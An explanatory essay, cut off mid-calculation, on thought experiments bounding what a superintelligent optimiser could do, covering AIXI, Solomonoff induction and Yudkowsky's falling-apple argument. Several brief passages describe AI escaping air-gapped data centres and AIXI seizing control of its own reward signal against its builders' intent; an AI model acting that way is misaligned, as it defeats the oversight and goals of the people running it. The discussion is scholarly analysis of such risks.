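# Thought experiments about the limits of a superintelligent optimiser

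## How can an impossible scenario set a limit on a possible machine?

In a thought experiment about superintelligence, a writer removes a constraint that limits every real machine and asks what a reasoning machine could do without it. The constraint may be the size of the computer, the time available for thought, or the fact that history happens only once. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this method in 1814, when he described an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and could therefore see the future as plainly as the past. Most modern scenarios come from researchers and essayists who try to forecast what machines far more intelligent than people could do.

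Some writers hope to show that no machine, however intelligent, could do a certain thing, while others hope to show that a superintelligent machine could do at least a certain thing, often a startling one. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) summarised the dispute. Excited writers expect machines to escape from data centres with no outside connection, or to build nanomachines from simple components. More sober writers reply that intelligence does not make the physically impossible possible, and the excited writers answer that people are poor judges of what is physically impossible. The dispute also matters to forecasters. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, asked how far progress could run once AI systems design better AI systems.

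### The terms

An *optimiser* is anything that makes outcomes ranked high by some standard more likely. A thermostat is a simple example, because it makes a room more likely to stay at 20 degrees. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the chess program Stockfish as a stronger case, because the game ends with the human's king in checkmate whatever the human tries. The definition doesn't require a mind, so it covers even the Outcome Pump, an imaginary time machine that keeps only the outcomes its user chose. This is a working definition, because an exact one has proved hard to find, although people tend to think they know optimisation when they see it, as *Defining optimization* notes.

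A *bit* measures both what an optimiser learns and what it achieves. In either case, one bit narrows the possibilities to a set with half the probability. Learning that a fair coin landed heads is one bit of information, and making it land heads is one bit of optimisation. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a general formula. If *p* is the probability that chance alone would produce an outcome ranked at least as high as the one the optimiser got, the optimisation is log₂(1/*p*) bits. An outcome in the best eighth of the possibilities counts for 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome for about 20. The figure depends on what would have happened anyway, so getting heads from a two-headed coin counts for 0 bits.

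A *superintelligence* is a reasoner far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, as the best chess programs already are at chess. It is still subject to physical law unless a scenario removes that restriction. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the most generous version of the idea: something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, that must still obey the physical laws of our universe. Read literally, the definition conflicts with itself, because physical laws also limit how much computing a given amount of matter can do. It still works for finding limits because, as the paper points out, a limit on this agent is also a limit on anything less intelligent.

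An *idealisation* is a real constraint that a scenario removes, such as friction in school physics problems. A *ceiling* is an upper bound on what any optimiser of the stated kind can do, just as 300 points is the upper bound on a score in a game of ten-pin bowling. A *floor* is a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. For example, if a ten-year-old can carry a suitcase upstairs, an adult who is at least as strong can carry it too, whatever else is true of the adult.

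The limit on a superintelligence can be very high. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, compares such limits to the heat of a supernova, which is finite but will still kill anyone in a flame-retardant suit. The limit can also be low enough to leave a superintelligence little room to outperform humans. Heninger and Johnson distinguish two such situations. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. We learn something surprising about machines only from the hard tasks.

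### Arguments for a ceiling

The argument has this form, for some task T:

1. An ideal agent, free of some real constraint, does at least as well at T as every physical agent.
2. The ideal agent cannot do T.
3. Therefore no physical agent can do T.

In symbols, let v(A) be the best score that an agent A can reach at a task, and let I be the ideal agent. If v(A) ≤ v(I) for every physical agent A, and v(I) ≤ c, then v(A) ≤ c for every physical agent. This argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises, especially *dominance*, the claim that the ideal agent does at least as well as every physical one.

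The usual reason to believe dominance is that an agent with more of some resource can leave the surplus unused. A computer with unlimited memory can run any program that a laptop can run, so if no program on the unlimited computer can solve a problem, no program on the laptop can either. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on reasoning about programs that would need impossibly large computers, relies on the inference that if infinite computing power cannot solve a problem, finite computing power cannot either.

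Without an argument of this kind, it is difficult to say where a ceiling lies, because the best human performance is not a reliable guide. *Relative ability*, which sorts machine performance into grades from "infrahuman" to "optimal", reports that Go masters had thought they were one or two stones (extra pieces at the start of a game) short of perfect play. After the program AlphaGo, they thought the gap was more like three or four. The ceiling for checkers, by contrast, is known, because computers could play it perfectly by 2007.

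A dominance argument fails when the agent in it is not as good as the writer supposed. Edgar Allan Poe made this mistake in 1836, when he argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess. He was writing about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that was then causing a sensation. Poe reasoned that a machine like Charles Babbage's calculating engine can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the last, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's will interrupts the sequence anyway. He was right that the Turk was not playing by machinery alone, since it had a man inside. But he had taken the most impressive machine he knew of as a measure of all machines, and it had not occurred to him that gears could search through a tree of possible moves and replies.

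Removing one constraint does not guarantee dominance either. Richard Kennaway remarked, in a comment on MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, that nobody can make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding it up a billionfold. Even an infinitely fast calculator would be worse than a child at describing a picture, so its failure at that task would not show that a real machine must fail too. A scenario may also impose a restriction that real machines escape. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical agent with unlimited computing power, interacts with its environment only through sense data and actions, and it cannot modify itself. A robot that can open its own casing has options that AIXI lacks, so anyone who applies a limit on AIXI to the robot has to show that those options make no difference.

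I suspect a more common mistake is to show that the ideal agent fails at task T and then draw a conclusion about a similar task. Being careful about dominance would not prevent this.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This limit holds even with unlimited memory, but it applies only to programs that must answer correctly in every case. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that the proof does not rule out a program that may answer "don't know", and that software engineers already use tools that give correct answers in some cases. A machine trying to improve its own code needs answers only about that code.

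The dispute over pinball involves the same gap. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk, and inferred a limit on any player's skill. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the piece also appeared, called the inference a non sequitur because the premises concern prediction and the conclusion concerns skill. The inference does need a further premise, that good play requires predictions nobody can make. That may hold once the ball is among the disks, but it is less plausible when a player can keep the ball away from them, and Heninger himself observes that players often improve by avoiding the chaos.

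### Arguments for a floor

Here the writer starts from an agent weaker than the machine in question:

1. A weaker stand-in could do T.
2. A superintelligence is at least as able as the stand-in.
3. Therefore a superintelligence could do T.

In symbols, if W is the stand-in and S the superintelligence, then v(W) ≥ f and v(S) ≥ v(W) together give v(S) ≥ f. The stand-in is usually human. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025) uses people with extraordinary skills to prompt readers to imagine what a machine could do if natural intelligence can already get that far. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), the stand-in is a whole civilisation, which supports his claim that a superintelligence could think of general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple. The method is attractive because nobody has to know how a superintelligence would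 work. The argument is also stronger when the stand-in is modest, whereas a ceiling argument is stronger when its ideal agent is as powerful as possible.

The usual problem is that the stand-in has something the real agent lacks. A locksmith with picks can open a door that a better locksmith without them cannot. Yudkowsky's civilisation has ten years to study each frame, and mathematicians who have spent generations inventing tools for other purposes. A machine may have equivalents of both, but anyone who uses the scenario to set a limit on the machine has to check whether the two have comparable time, data, prior knowledge, equipment and help from others.

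The claim that a superintelligence is "at least as able" also depends on how superintelligence is defined. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence, which exceeds humans in virtually all domains, and "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below human ability in others. A savant that proves theorems better than any mathematician might be hopeless at running a laboratory. Defining superintelligence as better than humans at nearly everything makes the premise easy to defend, but the floor then holds only for machines that meet the definition, and T could still be one of the exceptions that "nearly" allows.

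### When the ideal agent succeeds

If the ideal agent can do T, it does not follow that a real machine could, however advanced it is. v(I) is only an upper limit on v(A), so even when v(I) is high, v(A) could be anything from zero to v(I).

Chess shows how wide the gap can be between describing a solution and building a working machine. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The search is finite, because the rules limit how long a game can go on without a capture or pawn move, but no real computer could complete it. Shannon's program is an *unbounded solution*, a fully specified program that would solve the problem if computing power were unlimited. It took another 47 years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and even Deep Blue did not play perfectly. *Unbounded analysis*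 stresses that programmers needed several new ideas to get that far.

Shannon's program refuted Poe's claim that no machine could play chess, even in principle. An ideal agent's success removes the same kind of objection, but it leaves open whether the computation fits in a real computer, whether a method that needs less computation exists, and whether anyone will find that method.

Sometimes an impossible scenario fails to set a limit because the idealisation removes the difficulty being studied. *Unbounded analysis* describes an agent that must decide whether to build a successor with the same goals. The problem disappears if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but then the agent has to be larger than the successor. The purpose was to understand how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

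### The scenarios

The table lists the main scenarios by the constraint that each one lifts. Some do not fit neatly under ceiling or floor. Laplace, for instance, used his imagined intelligence to claim that prediction has no ceiling. The puzzle about a single observed bit began as a search for a ceiling on how much an agent can steer, but dr s (2023) concluded in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that the number of bits of optimisation can be arbitrarily large. The chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree because it has no idea of ladders is a reason to distrust ceilings that weaker minds propose for stronger ones.

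| Scenario | What it makes unlimited | What it keeps limited | Ceiling or floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Computing power | Sense data; access to its own workings | Ceiling on learning and planning |
| The falling apple | Thought about each frame | Data: three frames of video | Floor |
| A civilisation that thinks far faster than the world it observes | Time to think between observations | Human quality of thought; a slow channel to the outside | Floor |
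| Laplace's intelligence | Knowledge of the present; power of calculation | Nothing except the laws of nature | Neither: denies a ceiling on prediction |
| Pinball and other chaotic systems | Intelligence | Precision of measurement | Ceiling on prediction |
| The Outcome Pump | Number of attempts | Thought; what physics allows | Ceiling: no outcome that has zero probability |
| The single observed bit | Range of possible actions | Observation | A proposed ceiling that fails |
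| A computer at the limits of physics | Engineering skill | Matter, energy and the removal of heat | Ceiling on computing |
| A stronger player with fewer resources | Skill | Starting position | Either, depending on the contest |
| The chimpanzee in the tree | The gap between two minds | What physics allows | Neither: a doubt about ceilings |

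## What could an agent do with unlimited computing power?

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a program that would play perfect chess, which real chess programs only approximate. The machine follows every line of play to its end, then works backwards to find the value of every position it could reach. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and similar rules cover draws and losses. Shannon imagined two players with this ability, who would look at the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or both would agree a draw before anyone had moved.

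Shannon estimated how long a machine would take to search every line of play in chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10¹²⁰ lines. He wrote that at a million lines per second, the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years, though his figures actually give about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶. He also considered a dictionary that lists every possible position with the right move beside it. A machine with this dictionary would play just as perfectly. The dictionary would need about 10⁴³ entries, which is also impractical but smaller than the number of lines by a factor of 10⁷⁷. The search time therefore applies to only one method and doesn't establish how much computing perfect chess requires.

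A computer that could finish Shannon's chess search would be absurdly large but finite. According to *Unphysically large finite computer*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, a clever civilisation might get a googol (10¹⁰⁰) computations out of our universe, but reaching 10^(10¹⁰⁰) would require outlasting the decay of protons and getting round the second law of thermodynamics. A *hypercomputer* goes beyond any finite size and can answer questions that no ordinary computer can answer in every case, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The ideal reasoners that researchers use as limits on superintelligence need one. For practical purposes neither machine can exist, but the difference matters to the mathematics because infinite cases have pitfalls that finite ones avoid.

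### Predicting with every program at once

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a method for predicting the next item in a sequence by weighing every computable hypothesis about what produces it. Take a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. Most of the resulting programs are rubbish, but some print sensible sequences. The probability that the output begins with a string x is

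M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over every program p that makes U print something beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. (A program counts only once, however many useless bits could follow it.) Each extra bit halves a program's weight, because one more coin has to land the right way. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x).

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101, and only two programs fit. A 20-bit program alternates for ever, and a 30-bit program alternates for six digits and then prints 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so the method gives a 99.9% probability that the next digit is 0. If it is 1 instead, only the longer program still fits. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects the method with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and Epicurus' principle of keeping every explanation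 that fits.

The main theorem limits how much the method can get wrong. Let μ be the true process that generates the sequence, which may involve chance but must be computable, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. For binary sequences, as *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* gives the result, the total expected squared error over an infinite number of predictions is at most

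(ln 2 / 2) × K

plus a constant that depends on the choice of U. The error at each step is the difference between the predicted probability and the true one. For K = 1,000, a program of 125 bytes, the bound is about 347. If every prediction were off by 0.1, each would cost 0.01, and the method would use up its allowance after about 34,700 predictions. Since the sequence goes on for ever, the errors must shrink towards zero.

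The proof starts from the fact that the mixture M contains μ with a weight of about 2^(−K), so M gives every string at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that μ gives it. M's total *log loss*, the number of bits of surprise at what happens, can therefore exceed μ's by at most about K bits, however long the sequence. Converting from bits to natural units multiplies this bound by ln 2. By a standard inequality, the squared error is at most half the expected extra log loss, which gives the factor of 1/2.

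The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A short program can print a million 1s and then switch to 0s, and Solomonoff induction will probably be badly wrong at the switch. The bound also guarantees nothing useful about a short sequence from a complicated source, because 347 units of error can ruin every one of the first thousand predictions.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers a version of Solomonoff induction that starts with some background information. It proves that another predictor can do better only to the extent that information about the answer was built into it in advance. This is close to the dominance premise that a ceiling argument needs, but it allows a large exception. A predictor with a billion bits of relevant facts in its program could have a log loss up to about a billion bits lower. A trained language model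 may be such a predictor, so it could outperform Solomonoff induction for a long time if the latter had to start from nothing. A fair comparison requires giving Solomonoff induction the training data as well.

This universality requires a predictor that cannot be computed. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, a program can calculate the probability that it gives to a 1 at each step, and make the next bit 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half. Solomonoff induction avoids this result only because no program can compute its predictions, so none can carry out this construction against it.

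### Choosing actions as well

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent also has to act. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds planning to Solomonoff induction. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. If k is the present step and m the last one the agent cares about, AIXI takes the first action in the plan that achieves

max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

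with

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where this last sum runs over every program q that turns the actions a₁…aₘ into the percepts e₁…eₘ on the machine U. It is easiest to read the formula from the right.

- q is a program that might be the agent's world. It takes in actions and puts out percepts. Programs that would have produced a different past contribute nothing.
- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of that world, and it halves with every extra bit, as in Solomonoff induction.
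- rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward still to come in one possible future.
- Σ(e) adds up the possible percepts at a step according to their weights, which amounts to taking an average.
- max(a) picks the action with the highest average, given everything the agent will have seen by that step.

Shannon's search has the same structure as AIXI's. Both alternate between the machine's own best move and a response to it, which is the opponent's best reply in Shannon's search and an average over what the world might do in AIXI's.

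A small example shows the effect of the alternation. Suppose AIXI faces two levers, and lever A always gives half a point. Two programs fit its experience so far. In a 10-bit program, lever B never gives anything, and in a 12-bit program, B always gives a full point. The shorter program has four times the weight, so B has a one-in-five chance of giving a point. With one pull left, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.2. With n pulls left, the agent could try B once, stay with it if it gives a point and return to A if it doesn't. This plan is worth 0.2n + 0.8 × 0.5 × (n − 1) = 0.6n − 0.4, against 0.5n for always pulling A, so trying B is better when at least five pulls remain. The agent explores without a separate rule for curiosity because the formula already counts what it could do with the information.

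### Is AIXI a ceiling on all agents?

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) claimed that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". If so, no machine could do a task that AIXI can't. Researchers still use AIXI as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, uses it to try to bound superintelligence "from above", as a complement to extrapolating from today's systems.

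Dominance doesn't require the ideal agent to be buildable, so it is no objection that AIXI is uncomputable. For anyone who wants to turn AIXI into a design, Hutter offered a finite substitute called AIXI-tl. In a sense he makes precise, it does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per decision. It needs time of the order of t × 2^l, which is finite but impractically long for all but very short programs. Even if each program ran for a single step, a googol operations would only cover programs of up to about 332 bits, or 41 characters.

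A more serious problem is what "at least as good" means. Genewein and colleagues are careful to say that AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more, but not the highest reward in each one. For example, a crude program with a safe's six-digit combination written into it opens the safe at the first attempt, while AIXI, which has never seen the combination, may need hundreds of thousands of attempts. The crude program beats AIXI at this task because it has about 20 bits of information that AIXI lacks, so AIXI does not dominate every other program.

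I think the comparison is unfair and agents should start with the same information, but AIXI's starting point matters much more than a few facts about safes.

The weights in AIXI's formula depend on the universal machine U, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This is tolerable for prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing machines adds only a constant to the bound on errors. That constant can be enormous, and Sterkenburg notes that two machines can give a particular sequence very different probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no comparable protection against the choice of machine.

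Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It starts with any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish, that earns some reward. They add to AIXI's hypotheses a world that exactly matches its ordinary expectations while it obeys the rule, but never gives any reward again once it disobeys. They call this outcome hell. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and this world has a weight of about 99%, with the other 1% left to the ordinary mixture, any disobedient action has an expected value below 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys whenever it expects more than that from obeying. Experience never changes this, because the added world and the ordinary one predict the same percepts for an obedient agent, so their relative weights stay where they started. AIXI could tell them apart only by disobeying, which it won't risk.

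AIXI with a dogmatic prior can do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter consider a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a rule that gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for this rule, AIXI averages one third per bit, while coin flips would average one half. By at least one measure, such a prior does not require a very unusual machine. With the 99% figure, the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one using about 7 extra bits.

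The *indifference prior* scrambles the link between actions and outcomes so thoroughly that every policy is optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXI-tl from taking any action.

A predictor can recover from a bad choice of universal machine because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed. An agent may not recover, because it sees only the consequences of what it did. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it may never find out about a better policy that it didn't try. One remedy is to force the agent to explore. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp that does this and, on average over time, approaches the best achievable value in every computable environment, whatever the universal machine. However, it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly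 reduce its reward. It can also meet this standard of success by falling into a trap, because the best achievable value there may be close to zero.

AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This does not show that AIXI is better than other policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy, however bad, some computable environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes the alternative.

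So AIXI is a ceiling on only one score, the average over computable worlds as weighted by one particular machine. Leike and Hutter therefore call it a relative theory of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues still describe it as the strongest known theoretical upper bound, though they concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. Both descriptions can be true, but AIXI's failure at a task may come from its prior, so the failure alone doesn't show that no machine could do the task. The best policy for someone who already knows how a given world works does dominate every agent in that world, but it opens the safe at the first attempt, so the limit it sets is often too generous to be of interest.

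### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI is also separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his brain. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and because AIXI itself is uncomputable, none of those worlds contains it.

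AIXI can't account for some kinds of damage to its own computer. It can consider a world in which its percepts stop or its rewards fall to zero after an anvil drops on the computer, but not one in which the anvil breaks part of the computer and the agent goes on acting but chooses badly. This is because AIXI's formula assumes that every future action will be the one with the highest expected reward, whatever has happened to the hardware. A less capable robot that understands how its own hardware works could therefore outlast AIXI.

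The obvious repair is to stop treating actions as special and predict them together with percepts, as parts of one history. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant, *joint AIXI*, that does this with a single universal distribution. If an adversary picks the actions, the variant can fail to learn even a very simple world in which each percept just repeats the agent's last action. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to one allows it to learn deterministic worlds, though probably not worlds that involve chance. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences of actions that make it fail.

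A different repair uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents with the same oracle, which AIXI can't do. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is underappreciated, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle in the limit.

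Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) built a fuller theory on it in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as everything else. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In standard game theory, an agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself. One of these agents may instead treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the truth when the true universe is among its hypotheses, and they construct a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe as well as the agents themselves.

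Genewein and colleagues credit this work with addressing AIXI's inability to regard itself as part of the world and its inability to reason about other AIXIs. But the new agents still have unlimited computing power, so they never face an important constraint on physical machines. A machine that runs short of memory has a reason to acquire more, or to rewrite itself to need less. Wyeth and Hutter make the same complaint about reflective AIXI, saying it is unclear how the model treats recursive self-improvement, the ability that forecasters of superintelligence care about most.

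### What an unbounded solution is good for

The best argument for studying agents with unlimited computing power is that doing so separates two reasons for failure. Someone who can write a program for perfect chess but can't run it needs a faster method, while someone who couldn't write one even for a computer of unlimited size is missing an idea that faster hardware won't supply. Poe was in the second position with chess. AIXI was the first complete specification of a general agent that would work given unlimited computing power, and its defects are easier to discuss because they can be traced to specific parts of a formula. For example, AIXI would seize control of the source of its reward signal if that produced a higher signal than doing what its builders intended, because the formula maximises that signal.

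It is more doubtful whether the ideal also teaches us how to build real systems. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict text may be a bounded approximation to universal prediction. If so, adding planning to the network would resemble AIXI's recipe. They call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build an engine. Sterkenburg is more sceptical. The proof that Solomonoff induction works requires every hypothesis to have some positive weight, and it would also hold with many other sets of weights. So the theorem gives less support than it seems to for the popular lesson that good learners should prefer simplicity.

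Researchers who defend the method warn that it can simplify away the hard part of a problem, as with the agent that simulates its successor exactly. If a paper was too easy to write, that may be a sign of this mistake. The remedy is to state what the model left out and require the next attempt to include it.

We can also hide the hard part of a problem in a term that nobody knows how to calculate. Imagine a programmer who believes that an ideal chess program should choose the move with the greatest goodness. He writes the code that draws the board and reads the opponent's moves, uses random numbers as placeholders for goodness, and then discovers that he has no idea how to calculate it. Shannon's values for won, drawn and lost positions don't have this problem, because his search defines how to compute them. We could make the programmer's mistake with the anvil problem by adding to AIXI's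 formula a term for the expected loss from everything that might damage the agent's own processing. The formula would look complete, but nobody could write the program, even for a hypercomputer.

Some critics object to any use of hypercomputers because they think mathematics that starts from an impossible machine will mostly produce paradoxes. One answer is to require that an unbounded algorithm be a limit of bounded ones, so that a large enough ordinary computer could come as close to it as we like. Solomonoff induction meets only a weak form of this requirement. Its successive approximations converge on the right probability, but in general no one can tell how close they have come. Anyone using the method has to stop at some point and act on the current approximation. Sterkenburg observes that if a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's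 construction produces a sequence that this predictor will never learn.

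## How much could it infer from three frames of a falling apple?

A predictor with unlimited computing power still has to learn about its world from data. Yudkowsky wrote the short story *That Alien Message* to persuade readers that a capable enough mind would need much less data than they expect. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ would be 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one at a time, about a second apart. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The positions of the stars show no pattern, so most researchers study the order of the brightenings and dimmings, which gives them about one bit per second.

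The bits are highly repetitive. When the researchers cut the sequence into groups of 32, neighbouring groups differ in only a few places, and from the 16,385th bit onwards the whole sequence roughly repeats. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the obvious guess is a picture 512 cells wide with 32 bits in each cell. Those 32 bits divide into four 8-bit numbers, which could be the strengths of four colours. The stars stop flickering after 256 rows, having sent 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits in about a month and a half.

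Finding the shape of the grid is the least far-fetched step. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope beamed a picture into space as a string of 1,679 bits, and a recipient would have to work out the picture's width before seeing it. The senders made this easy by choosing a length that is the product of two primes, 23 and 73. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) reports on a mathematical method that looks for order in a string of bits and could reveal the number and size of the message's dimensions.

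In the story, the researchers soon find that a flat picture doesn't fit, because cells side by side resemble each other more than cells one above the other, and a flat picture on a symmetrical grid would not produce that difference. After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. Anyone can fit a complicated theory to data they have already seen, so the researchers occasionally show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who know nothing about the rest, and test the students' models on the remaining 224. The students reinvent both theories and find nothing better.

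A second grid arrives ten years after the first. It fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space to within 128 bits, and it looks nothing like the cellular automata predictions. Physicists write equations for the movements. The third grid, which arrives after another ten years, contains information about accelerations and requires a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

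### The claim about the apple

Yudkowsky then writes that, in our own universe, a Bayesian superintelligence (one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule) connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. It would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the machine would be directly considering it. The machine might guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

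He mentions the third frame because three frames are the fewest that can reveal an acceleration. If an object is at heights x₀, x₁ and x₂ in three frames, each a time Δt after the last, its acceleration a satisfies

x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀ = a × Δt²

At 30 frames per second, the right-hand side is about 1.1 centimetres for a falling apple. If a webcam covers one metre with 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 1 millimetre, so the effect is 11 pixels, which is easy to see. However, the machine gets this figure in pixels per frame squared, and can't convert it to metres per second squared unless it knows the apple's size and the time between frames.

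The rest of the argument depends on mathematics. Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, and Yudkowsky thinks the laws of physics are not very complicated in an absolute sense. A civilisation that had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat grid would still have invented vector spaces and projections, so it could try the right idea when the data arrived.

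Some of the first readers doubted that the civilisation was a fair stand-in for a machine. One pointed out that the people in the story have already measured the laws of their own world and can interpret the grids by modifying those laws. A machine that had seen only three frames would have no such laws to modify. Another reader argued that the machine would need comparisons. To learn what dropping a rock does, it would have to see a rock that nobody dropped. Yudkowsky's remarks about vector spaces partly answer the first objection. They show that the machine could think of a theory, but not that it would have any reason to believe it.

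### What one bit can tell

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. Each new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. The word "expected" matters, because a lucky bit can eliminate much more. Suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability p. A 1 then eliminates 1 − p of the probability, and a 0 eliminates p. The average is

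p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

which is one half when p is one half, and less otherwise. If p is 1%, a 1 would eliminate 99% of the probability, but it would rarely appear, and the average is about 2%.

A reasoner that eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses with each bit of data needs about 30 bits to single out one hypothesis among a billion equally likely ones. A reasoner that eliminates only a quarter with each bit needs about 72 bits, so it can catch up by collecting more data if the extra data are relevant.

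By this measure, three frames are plenty. Three grids of the size in the story hold about 12.6 million bits. Estimates on LessWrong of the length of the laws of physics range from about 500 to a few thousand bits. Even a kilobyte, which is 8,000 bits, would be less than a thousandth of the data in the three grids.

Yudkowsky adds two qualifications. A repetitive message can't convey more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with across the worlds the reasoner considers possible. The second qualification limits what the apple can reveal, because a film could contain a trillion bits and still have none that bear on whether Newton or Einstein was right about gravity.

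### titotal's objections

People who think Yudkowsky exaggerates what intelligence can do without experiments often criticise the passage. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI called it "Exhibit A". The most detailed criticism came in 2023 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal.

titotal takes Yudkowsky to be making two claims. After three frames of a falling apple, a superintelligence would give a high probability to Newton's law of gravity, and after one frame of an apple and one of grass, it would give a decently high probability to general relativity. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, since a hypothesis can be under consideration without being likely. titotal acknowledges that a machine could also "invent" the equations while playing with mathematics, but argues that the words "dominant hypothesis" imply a deduction from the evidence.

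titotal also grants the machine a good deal. It can decode the image files, and it can do any mathematics it needs. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre move further than those near its edges, while some disappear on one side and others appear on the other. The machine could infer from this that the red patch is a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame would let it start on theories of acceleration.

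Once 20 frames have shown the apple accelerating at a constant rate, the 21st adds very little, and the 2,001st adds even less. Pixels are redundant in the same way. titotal compares a 400-megapixel camera with Nintendo's Game Boy camera and points out that neither would record much in a dark room with the lens cap on.

Newton's law also holds that the apples attract each other, and no webcam could detect this. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, with their centres half a metre apart. The force between them is

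F = G × m² / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

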